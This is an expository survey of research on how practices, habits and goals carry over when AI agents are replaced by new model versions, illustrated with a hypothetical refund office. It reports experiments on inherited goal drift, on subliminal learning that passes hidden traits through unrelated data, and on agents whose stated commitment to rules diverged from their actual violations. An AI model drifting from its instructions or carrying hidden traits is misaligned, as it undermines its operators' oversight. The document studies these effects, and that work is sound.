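With the stored state, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Based on the unrounded rates, switching between GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Both changes were statistically significant. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek was about as much as one model varied between sessions, so it didn't count as drift.

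These changes are small as a share of decisions, but GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and Gemma in 2.9%, so an office that moved from Gemma to GLM could expect about twice as many violations. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kang and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for the fact that some would seem significant by chance. Even a simple correction for the three pairs of models would make the 2.5-point shift insignificant and the 3.3-point shift borderline.

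The evidence that the stored state affected Gemma is stronger. The stored state raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points. It raised DeepSeek's by 1.2 points and lowered GLM's by 0.2, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Gemma's compliance rose most, by 10 points, when somebody argued that a rule didn't apply, roughly as a customer does when asking for a refund on day 41. The 10-point figure comes from only 120 runs per condition.

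Giving GLM and Gemma the same recorded state did not make them behave more alike. GLM complied about 2.8 points more often than Gemma without the state, but 3.3 points less often with it.

The added paragraph in the fourth condition was a simple attempt at a remedy, telling the agent that its backend had recently changed but its identity and values had not, and that it should return to its documented principles if it noticed any drift. Compliance rose by 1.5 points for GLM and fell by 1.4 for Gemma and 0.6 for DeepSeek, but none of these changes was significant. More specific instructions might work better. All three models already complied more than 90% of the time, so the experiment had little room to detect an improvement.

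This experiment is weak evidence about what happens to unwritten habits, because the rules stayed in the prompt in every condition. An agent that paid the refund office's longtime customer on day 41 would probably have counted as breaking them. Kang and colleagues also wrote the memories themselves, so the agents inherited a description of good conduct, whereas a new model in a working office inherits whatever its predecessor happened to write down.

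### What notes and tables preserve

In September 2026, Goyal and Ray tested memories that models had written. They generated 48 artificial histories of an agent's work and used random codes as the facts, so no model could know the answers from its training. Each history came with 160 questions. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into free-form notes and tables with fixed fields. Each then answered the questions from its own records and from the other's.

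| Record | Model answering | Correct, from its own record | Correct, from the other model's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed table | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed table | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When the records were tables, it made almost no difference which model had written them. But Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's. Because these two effects nearly cancel out, Goyal and Ray found no average loss in their planned test. An operator who changes models switches in only one direction, though, and so gets the whole gain or the whole loss.

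Most errors began when a model wrote the notes. To locate them, Goyal and Ray gave the reader the exact note that should have contained the answer, and then the original event. Answers from notes fell 58 points short of perfect accuracy on average. About 47 of those points came from facts the writer had left out or distorted, and about four from failures to find the right note. The other eight remained even when the reader saw the original event. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65%. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help, presumably because it couldn't restore missing facts.

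Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes, aiming for 90% of the accuracy the new model would have had with its own notes. Working only from the old notes, neither model reached this target for any of the 48 histories. With the full original history, Qwen reached it for 34 of them, at a median cost of about 76 cents each. Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit every time before finishing. A refund office that keeps its case log may therefore be able to rebuild its notes after a swap, but only if the new model can complete the repair.

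Keeping the full log doesn't guarantee that a model will get the right part of it. Qwen answered 91% of the questions correctly when it read whole histories. But reading long logs in full takes a lot of compute, and a search tool that picked out passages instead found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. Even with the log intact, an operator could also make the mistake of upgrading only part of the search index. When Goyal and Ray rebuilt the whole index with a newer version of the search software, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When they rebuilt half of it, accuracy rose by only 5.0 points, and the system gave no error message.

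Goyal and Ray designed the fields in the fixed tables around the kinds of facts that the histories contained, which a real office might not be able to do. They measured only whether a model could recall facts, not what goals it would pursue.

### Reading another model's notes

A model may have trouble using another model's notes even when they are complete. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had seven models write notes for questions that require several facts, then had every model answer from every model's notes. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. On average, models scored higher with their own notes than with other models' notes, by 13.7 points on one set of questions and 25.9 on another, though each set had only 34 questions.

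Wording alone seemed to affect the answers. Yang and colleagues had a model restate the same facts in four ways, keeping the names, numbers and dates. The different versions led to conflicting answers on 21% to 71% of the questions, depending on the question set.

They then trained two small models as translators. One turns the old model's notes into plain evidence, and the other presents that evidence in a form suited to the new model, such as a bare list or a table. With the translators, models no longer did better with their own notes than with other models' notes. Average scores rose from 29.7 to 57.3 on one set and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the other. Scores rose even when models read their own notes, so the translators must have improved the notes as well as adapting them.

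A translator of this kind could help with an overnight swap, but it might remove something the office needs. In one example, the translator kept two film directors' years of birth and dropped the old model's remark about what to look up next. Yang and colleagues recommend that translators favour neutral evidence over conclusions. That makes sense for factual questions, but in the refund office, "we pay these claims because we want to keep the customers" is a conclusion, and a translator might delete it while keeping every date and amount.

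The agent in *RPMem* (2026) stores what it has learned from past sessions as numbers rather than as text. The experimenters changed its model halfway through a series of sessions, kept the accumulated memory, and adapted only the component that makes the memory usable by the new model. The agent answered 85.4% of questions correctly after moving from a smaller Qwen model to a larger one, and 76.0% after moving the other way. This kind of memory could carry over things nobody thought to write down, but an owner couldn't read it to find out what they were.

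### Habits in a full log

A full log records how the old model worked as well as the facts. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that new models pick up the old model's habits from the log. Their agents shopped online, planned trips and searched the web in series of tasks, where later tasks depended on earlier ones. Partway through a series, another model took over and received the complete record of its predecessor's reasoning and actions.

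In one example, a small Qwen model working from its own record searched with short queries and bought the wrong item. After inheriting a larger model's record, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one. Both records contained the same correct purchases, so the difference came from how the larger model had made them. The larger model also picked up bad habits from the small model's record. It usually paid attention to the budget and checked its work, but after inheriting that record it did so almost as rarely as the small model.

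Choi and colleagues measure this with a ratio. They take the new model's behaviour with the old log, subtract its behaviour with its own log, and divide by the difference between the two models when each has its own log. Suppose the refund office's old model approves 80% of late claims from longtime customers. The new model would approve 20% with its own log, but approves 65% after reading the old one. The ratio is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.75. A ratio of 0 would mean that the old log had no effect on the new model's approval rate, and a ratio of 1 that it raised the rate all the way to the old model's 80%. If both models approve 80% with their own logs, the new model has the habit without the old log, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

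Summaries greatly reduced the transfer of habits, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When the small Qwen model took over from the larger one, it completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 14.7% with summaries. When the larger model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% with the full record and 29.9% with summaries, although it would have done better by handling the whole series itself. In later tests with several swaps, Choi and colleagues summarized only the weaker model's work and kept the stronger model's in full. This beat passing on the full record in all 16 comparisons.

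Most upgrades replace a weaker model with a stronger one, so the owner of the refund office may face an awkward choice. The full log is the record most likely to pass on the leniency, but also the most likely to limit the new model's performance. The owner may not even have the full log, because the standard interfaces for Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't give operators the raw reasoning. When Choi and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their records and kept the actions, new models picked up far fewer of the old habits.

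These are habits of working, such as checking a budget, and a goal might not pass on in the same way. The results don't prove that habits caused the changes in performance, because a stronger model's record also contains more useful information. The changes were smaller but still present when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which the earlier tasks had succeeded and failed in exactly the same pattern. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports similar evidence from coding agents. A cheaper model that took over from a more expensive one did worse work if it received only the changes to the code and not the record of how its predecessor had made them.

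Even a short conversation can influence the model that continues it. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models take over each other's conversations for the final reply. In one test, the questions concerned a passage that stayed in view throughout, so the new model could have ignored the earlier answers and checked the text. Its score still rose or fell by up to about four points depending on which model had written those answers. In another test, users added formatting and wording requirements over three turns. A model's success rate ranged from eight points lower to 13 points higher than when it handled the whole conversation itself. In each test, about a quarter of the 72 pairings showed a statistically significant effect, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance.

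An operator who switches between models from the same maker may still see performance change. Among OpenAI's GPT-5 models, switching had almost no effect in the test with the passage, which Khraishi and colleagues attribute to shared conventions. But in the other test, GPT-5-nano scored almost 11 points higher when GPT-5.2 had begun the conversation.

### When the log and the instructions disagree

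A new model could also inherit its predecessor's departures from the goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to protect the environment. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, gradually shifted from pursuing profit toward protecting the environment. Newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba kept to the profit goal for all 30 rounds when they ran the fund from the start.

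Each newer model then took over the fund from GPT-4o-mini after round 30, with the original instructions and the full transcript. Menon and colleagues scored drift from 0 to 1. When the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the share invested in the wrong stocks. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

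In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to reduce emissions for 32 rounds and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund until ten rounds after the switch, when another model took over. Of the replacement models, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones they had inherited along with the transcript.

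The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had instructions to put insured patients first and faced pressure to go by medical need instead. Nearly all the models returned to their instructions after inheriting a transcript in which the agent had strayed from them. Menon and colleagues think this was mainly because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The fund experiment used only one transcript in its main test. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist the effect better.

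A model that resists drift better would not necessarily suit the refund office, because paying a refund on day 41 counts as drift from the written 30-day rule. A model that copies its predecessor's departures from the instructions would keep paying late refunds. One that behaves as GPT-5.1 did in the fund might read the same log, notice that the old agents had strayed from the rule, and go back to refusing them. Unless the instructions mention the exception, the new model has to work out whether the old agents were breaking the rule or applying it as the owner wanted.

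Menon and colleagues also tested changing the instructions while keeping the same model. After 15 rounds of seeking profit, they gave the agent new standing instructions to minimize emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

Tallam (2026) reports a similar result in *Layered Mutability* from changing an agent's description of itself. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and its original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to call for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five risky workplace tasks. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after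 the change and fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained.

Five tasks and one model are not much evidence, and Tallam's follow-up with two other models makes the result harder to interpret. The memories were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, but the agents' answers stayed nearly as far from the originals after Tallam restored the original description as before. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration, perhaps because the stored answers were so short. Any extra text in the context might therefore change an agent's behaviour, whether or not it records a habit. Tallam didn't change the model in either experiment, but an owner who corrects a new agent by editing its instructions could have the same difficulty if the old notes are still in its context.

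Memories also influenced every model in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). Agents used their tools worse with biased memories than with neutral ones, even though each memory included enough context to judge its relevance. But memories had little effect on two of the three models that Kang and colleagues tested. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues' memories encouraged agents to follow rules, which they already did most of the time, while the biased memories pushed agents away from what they would otherwise have done.

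### The same record and a different decision

The easiest way to check an agent after a swap is to ask it what it will do. Kang and colleagues asked before every case, and a judge rated the agent's commitment to the rules from 1 to 5. Every model scored at least 4 in every run, including the runs without stored state, and the baseline averages ranged from 4.90 to 4.98. The agents then broke the rules in about 3% to 6% of baseline runs. The answers were so alike that the owner couldn't have used them to tell Gemma from GLM, or an agent that had the memories from one that didn't. A question about a specific policy might have revealed more, but Kang and colleagues didn't try one.

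A record survives a swap if the new agent can find it and repeat it accurately, as both of Goyal and Ray's models could with the fixed tables. Whether the new agent also acts on the record as the old one did depends on how much weight the new model gives it compared with its instructions, other records and training. Menon and colleagues' agents had the profit goal in their instructions throughout, but some still held the wrong stocks even when they could identify that goal.

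An owner can test for this before a swap. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the candidate model. The refund office could take a hundred late claims that the old agents decided, hide the decisions, and give the claims to the new model three times: once with the full log of other cases, once with only the notes, and once with only the written rule. Suppose the old agents approved 60. If the new model approves about 60 with the log and 20 with the notes, it is getting the habit from the log, and the owner shouldn't replace the log with a summary. If it approves about 60 even with only the written rule, the leniency comes from its own training, and the owner will have to repeat the test before the next upgrade.

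## Experiments and arguments about collectives made of identical copies

The agents in those experiments worked alone, whereas the refund office runs ten copies of one model. Copying lets an operator preserve goals in a way that no human office can. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes this method for emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner would save one emulation and test copies of it, using staged situations and direct inspection of the software, until their loyalties were clear. Every later copy would start with those loyalties. Experience might still change a copy's values, so the owner would delete each copy, with its consent, after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh copy of the saved original.

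In Simmel's account, the clergy stays the same because old priests initiate new ones. Shulman's scheme involves no initiation and keeps the goals fixed through constant replacement. Shulman thinks a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police this way, either to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

Operators can already do something similar with a language model agent by clearing its notes and context, which returns it to its original state. But if the refund office's habit of paying on day 41 exists only in the notes, clearing them deletes the habit too.

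### Exact storage and the firm of copies

Digital files can also last a very long time. Suppose each bit of a stored model has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a year, and the operator keeps several copies and restores every bit to the majority value once a year. With three copies, an error survives only if two of them are corrupted at the same bit in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. A model a trillion bits long would then pick up about three errors a year. With five copies, it would pick up about one every 100,000 years.

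This is part of the case that AI could lock in a set of values for a very long time. The argument is simplest if a system keeps its goals in a file separate from the rest of its thinking, because its owner could then improve everything else without changing that file. According to the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman sees no reason why using one small file throughout a large system should be less efficient than using many different ones. But current language models have no such file. Whatever inclines the refund agents to pay or refuse is spread through the same weights as their grammar and arithmetic, so an operator would have to store the whole model to preserve it exactly.

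In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers how copying AIs would change companies. Human firms can't clone their culture, because it depends on people. A firm of AIs could copy its best engineer, with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", or a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of the chief executive could fill all the management posts, and none would pursue their own aims at the firm's expense. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects a worse conflict between the AIs running the firm and its shareholders, who would understand far less about the firm than the AIs did.

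These arguments are strong as long as the operator keeps running the same weights. Copying a refund agent preserves knowledge the agent can't put into words, because the copy has the weights that produce it. Changing to a new version may lose that knowledge, because the new version has different weights.

Shulman also gives a reason why owners might not keep the same weights. Competition could force everyone to adopt a change that made emulations more productive, even if it risked altering their values. The owner of the refund office faces a mild form of this pressure when a rival's newer model handles claims at half the cost.

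### Conventions among copies

Copies of one model can develop a shared practice without a teacher. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired two copies at random from a group of 24. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The copies had a memory of their last five rounds, and their instructions didn't mention a larger group.

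The groups came to use a single letter with each of the four models tested. This took about 15 rounds of play with three of the models and longer with the oldest, Meta's Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

The researchers then offered only two letters, Q and M. Groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2, even though a lone agent with no history picked each letter about half the time. Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias in Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well, but its groups settled on M in only 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

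The bias comes from how agents respond to experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner almost always repeated the letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. After two failures, however, the agent favored M. If it had played M and then Q, it chose M next 85% of the time, but if it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An impartial agent would have returned to its first letter equally often in both cases. Such small asymmetries don't appear when someone questions an agent with no history, and they accumulate as the group plays.

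The refund office's owner could therefore test one new agent, find that it approves and refuses day-41 claims equally often, and still end up with ten agents that always refuse them. The test on old claims recommended earlier would reveal this only if all ten agents took it together and could see one another's decisions. However, Ashery and colleagues rewarded agents for matching each other. Refund agents that decide alone and never see one another's decisions have no such reason to converge.

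*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extends this work by showing that interaction among copies can strengthen a bias the model already has, create a new one, or override the model's own preference. Above a critical group size, deterministic equations predict the outcome. Chance may therefore decide which practice a small office adopts, while a collective of thousands would settle on the same practice every time it started from the same position.

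### Giving a new version the old convention

Ashery and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a model swap. They started groups in which every agent remembered only successful rounds with the same letter, as if the group had long agreed on it. Groups running Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept whichever letter they remembered. Groups running Llama 3.1 kept M if they started with it, but immediately switched to M if they started with Q.

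If an operator had upgraded a group that used Q from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the new agents would have dropped Q, even though each would have had a record of it working perfectly and none would have gained by changing first. The experiment involved no real handover, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Each model also had only three to ten runs. A letter is a weaker kind of practice than a refund habit, because agents can't record a reason for it in their notes. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that records alone determine which practices a collective keeps.

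They then added agents that always played the other letter, and counted how many it took to convert the group:

| Model | Agents in group | Needed to turn M into Q | Needed to turn Q into M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Similar experiments on people suggest a threshold of about 25%. The threshold varies so widely among the models that a new version could keep an office's practice and still make it far easier to overturn. Some of the difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 may come from the method, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five and the researchers judged success differently.

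The table also gives a rough idea of how many old agents an operator might have to keep after an upgrade. Restoring Q in a group running Llama 3.1 took ten stubborn agents out of 24, or about four in an office of ten. A single veteran kept on to give advice might make no difference. Real veterans would probably be less effective than these agents, which ignored everything their partners did.

When most members stay, they can absorb newcomers who disagree. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a game much like Duffy and Lafky's, in groups of four. At round 10 or round 20, they replaced four of the twelve with agents whose instructions set the standard for what people ought to contribute at half the prevailing one. Five rounds after the replacement at round 20, the newcomers and the rest were contributing nearly the same amounts. When the replacement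 came at round 10, part of the gap remained, perhaps because the norm had had less time to establish itself. Groups that could talk before contributing recovered best.

These newcomers ran on the same model as everyone else and differed only in their prompts. Eight experienced agents remained to influence them, whereas an overnight swap leaves none. The models were small and fairly old, and included GPT-4o-mini and a version of Llama 3.1 much smaller than the one Ashery and colleagues used.

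### The majority and the model's bias

In all these groups, agents are influenced by both the other agents' choices and their model's own bias. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures the two influences separately. The study recorded how often agents chose one of two opinions as the balance of opinion in the group varied, then fitted the results with the Curie–Weiss model, a physics model of magnets. It compared groups of 20 to 500 agents running Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini. In larger groups, the majority's influence was about the same or slightly stronger, and the model's own bias tended to be weaker. Large groups may therefore be somewhat better at holding an opinion that their members wouldn't choose alone.

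A simple version of the model can be applied to the refund office. Let *m* be the balance of recent decisions on late claims from longtime customers, from +1 if the office paid them all to −1 if it refused them all. The chance that an agent pays the next one is

½ [1 + tanh(β*m* + *h*)],

where β is the pull of the majority, *h* is the model's bias, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. Take β to be 1.5, an invented figure. If the old version had a slight bias towards paying, *h* = 0.1, a large office running it would settle at paying 95% of these claims.

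Suppose the owner now replaces every agent, and the new agents treat the logged decisions as they would colleagues' decisions. Without a log, they start from an even balance, *m* = 0.

| New version's bias, *h* | Claims an agent pays if the balance is even | Claims the office ends up paying, with the log | Claims the office ends up paying, without the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 95% | 95% |
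| −0.1 | 45% | 90% | 5% |
| −0.3 | 35% | 3% | 3% |

The log makes no difference in the first row, because the new version would have been lenient anyway. In the second row it decides the outcome, and the same ten copies become lenient if the log was saved and strict if it wasn't. In the third row the agents begin by paying most claims, following the log, but each refusal makes the next more likely and the office becomes strict. The threshold is a bias of about −0.21, at which an agent facing an even balance pays 40% of the time. Two versions on either side of the threshold could behave almost identically in a test, yet produce one lenient office and one strict one.

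Replacing the agents a few at a time would delay the collapse in the third row. The first newcomer, surrounded by lenient colleagues, would pay 89% of the claims. The group would stay lenient until just over 70% of its agents were new, when too few veterans would remain to sustain the leniency. Staggering the upgrade would give the owner time to notice the change, but preventing it would require keeping more than a quarter of the old agents indefinitely.

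### Whole societies on different models

How the members of a collective deal with one another can also depend on the model. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave fifty agents different personas, let them write their own memories, and left them to talk on three simulated social platforms with no task. They ran the simulation ten times on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Each time, the agents first talked widely and then narrowed to a few lasting partners, defined as those contacted in at least seven consecutive hourly windows. Of 37 measures of the society, 32 were stable from run to run. Some pairs also formed in run after run, more often than sociable personalities alone could explain.

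The researchers then ran the same fifty personas on other models. An agent kept an average of 3.2 of its 49 possible partners on Qwen, 2.6 on Llama 4 Scout, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM and Gemini had only one run each, but the ten Qwen runs were so alike that differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's average was close to Qwen's, but particular pairs no longer recurred more often than chance predicted. Agents in a collective can therefore keep about as many partners on a new model even though the pattern of who works with whom changes.

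Each of these worlds started afresh, so the experiment doesn't show whether existing partnerships would survive if the model were swapped halfway through. The number of partners also depended on the agents' personas. Giving Qwen agents a different set of personas raised the average from 3.2 partners to 13.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also found systematic differences between models when groups of agents shared a resource that they could exhaust. The agents propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them, and every agent then sees the exact wording of the winning rule. The agents judge for themselves, without a formula, whether someone has broken it, so the same wording can amount to different rules under different models, as "use discretion with late claims" might.

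Alisch and colleagues also exchanged parts of agents while keeping the model the same. They paired one agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona with each of twenty ordinary agents, and swapped either their personas or their accumulated memories. On a set of personality tests, either swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, and memory had slightly more effect. Another donor might give a different figure, since all twenty pairs shared the same one.

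In a running world, an agent's memory sometimes determined its behaviour completely. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting by the end of its run. When an ordinary agent received the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history but kept its own persona, it took no actions over the next 24 hours, compared with 49 with its own history. Alisch and colleagues conclude that behaviour follows the memory and not the persona, but the reverse exchange supports this less well, because the authoritarian agent took only four actions with the ordinary agent's history.

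So copies of one model diverge quickly once they keep separate memories, which Shulman wanted to prevent by deleting the copies. A memory can also carry behaviour from one agent to another very effectively when both run on the same weights. The Q and M groups suggest that an operator shouldn't count on the same effect across versions.

Keeping the same weights can be difficult. Alisch and colleagues say they chose a model they could run on their own machines because commercial providers identify models by name and update them without notice. A refund office that rents its model may be unable to check whether Monday's copies have the same weights as Friday's.

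### Copies that rewrite their own notes

Even without an upgrade, a collective can pass its practices down a chain of sessions, each reading notes from the last and leaving new ones for the next. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying how norms change in chains of communicating agents, and their measurements allow a rough calculation. A Llama 3.1 agent chose Q again 98.9% of the time after two successful rounds with Q, and chose M again 99.9% of the time after two with M. If each agent in a chain read that its predecessor had succeeded twice with one letter, chose a letter, and recorded two successes with its own choice, a chain that began with Q would still have about an 80% chance of using Q after 20 handovers. In the very long run, it would spend about 92% of its time on M.

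Griffiths and Kalish's theorem requires learners to share one prior, and copies of a single version come closer to this than any group of people. But the direction of the drift can depend on small details of the record. With only one remembered success instead of two, the same agents chose Q again 99.7% of the time and M again 99.0% of the time, and the chain would end up favouring Q. Rates this close to 100% are hard to measure precisely, so the long-run figures are only illustrative.

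Shulman's resets avoid such a chain because every copy comes directly from the saved original. Rereading the founders' cases would have much the same effect in the refund office.

### Ten copies and ten varied newcomers

Suppose the refund office's log is lost and ten newcomers must judge late claims for themselves. Suppose first that they are people hired separately from a pool in which half would pay 90% of the longtime customers and half would pay only 10%. The office will probably contain some of each. Customers with the same story will get different answers, somebody will complain, and the clerks will have to discuss the policy. A lenient clerk can then argue for the old habit even though nobody who practised it is left.

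Now suppose the newcomers are ten copies of a new model, which is equally likely to be the 90% kind or the 10% kind. The copies agree with one another without training. If the model is strict, the office refuses nine in ten longtime customers, and the few exceptions look like mistakes.

Statisticians can express the difference as a number of independent opinions. If any two members' decisions have correlation ρ, then *n* members count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For these copies ρ is 0.64, so ten of them count as about 1.5 independent clerks. Adding more copies hardly helps, since a thousand would count as less than 1.6.

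The correlation depends on how strongly the model leans. If the two kinds of model would pay 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, ρ falls to 0.04 and ten copies count as about seven clerks. Copies with identical weights can still make different decisions. The lone agents choosing between Q and M, for example, split almost evenly. Copies tend to make the same decisions when the model has a strong inclination, which is also when a new version can change an office the most.

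A strict version is easier to correct because the ten agents are identical. The owner can change all of them at once by adding one sentence, "pay longtime customers who are a few days late", but would have to persuade ten clerks individually. The owner has to find the problem first, though, because ten agents that share an inclination are unlikely to report it as an error.

Mixing models would restore some of the missing disagreement. Shulman proposes a similar mix for treaties between distrustful states, with inspection teams made up of copies from each side, any of which could raise the alarm. In the refund office, five agents could run on the new version and five on a model from another maker, with each half reviewing the other's refusals. The two models might still share a bias, especially if they were trained on similar text, and neither would have any record of day 41 unless the owner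 had kept the cases.

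## Whether an old model can teach its successor

Replacing every AI model at once may still leave room for some mentoring. Old and new agents normally never work side by side, but not every part of mentoring requires them to meet. In the human refund office, mentoring includes demonstration, as when a new clerk watches an experienced one pay a longtime customer on day 41. If the new clerk then refuses a similar claim, a colleague corrects the mistake. The new clerk can also ask why the office makes these exceptions, and feels some social pressure to make them because nine other people would think a refusal was mean.

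An old model can give its successor demonstrations and corrections during training, and it can answer questions later if somebody keeps it running. Social pressure is harder to reproduce because it requires several old agents working alongside the new ones, and an overnight swap removes all the old agents.

### Demonstration and correction in training

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses two forms. In hard-label distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns to produce text like it, much as a new clerk learns from watching. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and at each word, training moves its probabilities for every possible next word towards the teacher's. This is closer to correction, because the training depends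 on what the student wrote.

Training of this kind reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the two models. If the student gives an option probability *q* and the teacher gives it *p*, the divergence is the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over all the options. If the old refund model would pay a late claim with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.3, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. Once training has raised the new model's probability to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.03.

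Older models also write and grade training material. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude writes example conversations, responds to them and ranks possible responses, and Anthropic can use the results to train later versions.

In all these cases, the developer does the training. The teacher is a general-purpose model that wasn't given the refund office's notes, so it can't pass on a habit that exists only in them. If the provider lets customers train its models further, it would be more useful for the office's owner to train the new model on the old agents' decisions. The old agents would decide a thousand invented late claims, using their notes and log. The two models would never have to run at the same time. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues needed as few as 50 decisions with explanations to change how their models handled exceptions.

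The new model might learn more than the owner intended. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that even narrow training often has broad effects. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it's talking to. Training on a thousand lenient refunds could likewise teach a model that deadlines don't matter.

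### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A student can also pick up a trait from examples that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. This was the teacher.
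2. They had the teacher write lists of numbers and removed any that referred to the animal.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt, on 10,000 of these examples.
4. They asked the trained copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

The student often came to favour the teacher's animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original experiments reliably found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also found it in a Qwen model. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

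Blank and colleagues explain the effect through activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Telling the teacher that it loves cats shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. That shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which makes it favour cats too. For four of the 16 animals tested, neither adding the vector directly to the model nor training on the teacher's numbers produced the preference.

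In this experiment, the preference passed from the teacher's instructions into the student's weights. The refund agents might pass on leniency in the same way, even if the new model trained only on their customs forms. But a preference for cats is a weak stand-in for a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these experiments can't tell whether the student acquires the teacher's liking for an animal or just a tendency to mention it. A refund model might likewise mention longtime customers constantly and still refuse them refunds.

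Researchers also dispute whether the effect would occur in ordinary model development. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues produced it while changing all the weights, though in a very small model.

### A successor on a different base

A developer may build a new version by training an existing base model further or by starting with a new one. The original experiments found subliminal learning when teacher and student shared a base model, but generally not otherwise. Blank and colleagues attribute this to models representing the same concept differently. When they added OLMo's own steering vector for a trait to OLMo, it became worse at predicting the number lists that Qwen had written with the same trait.

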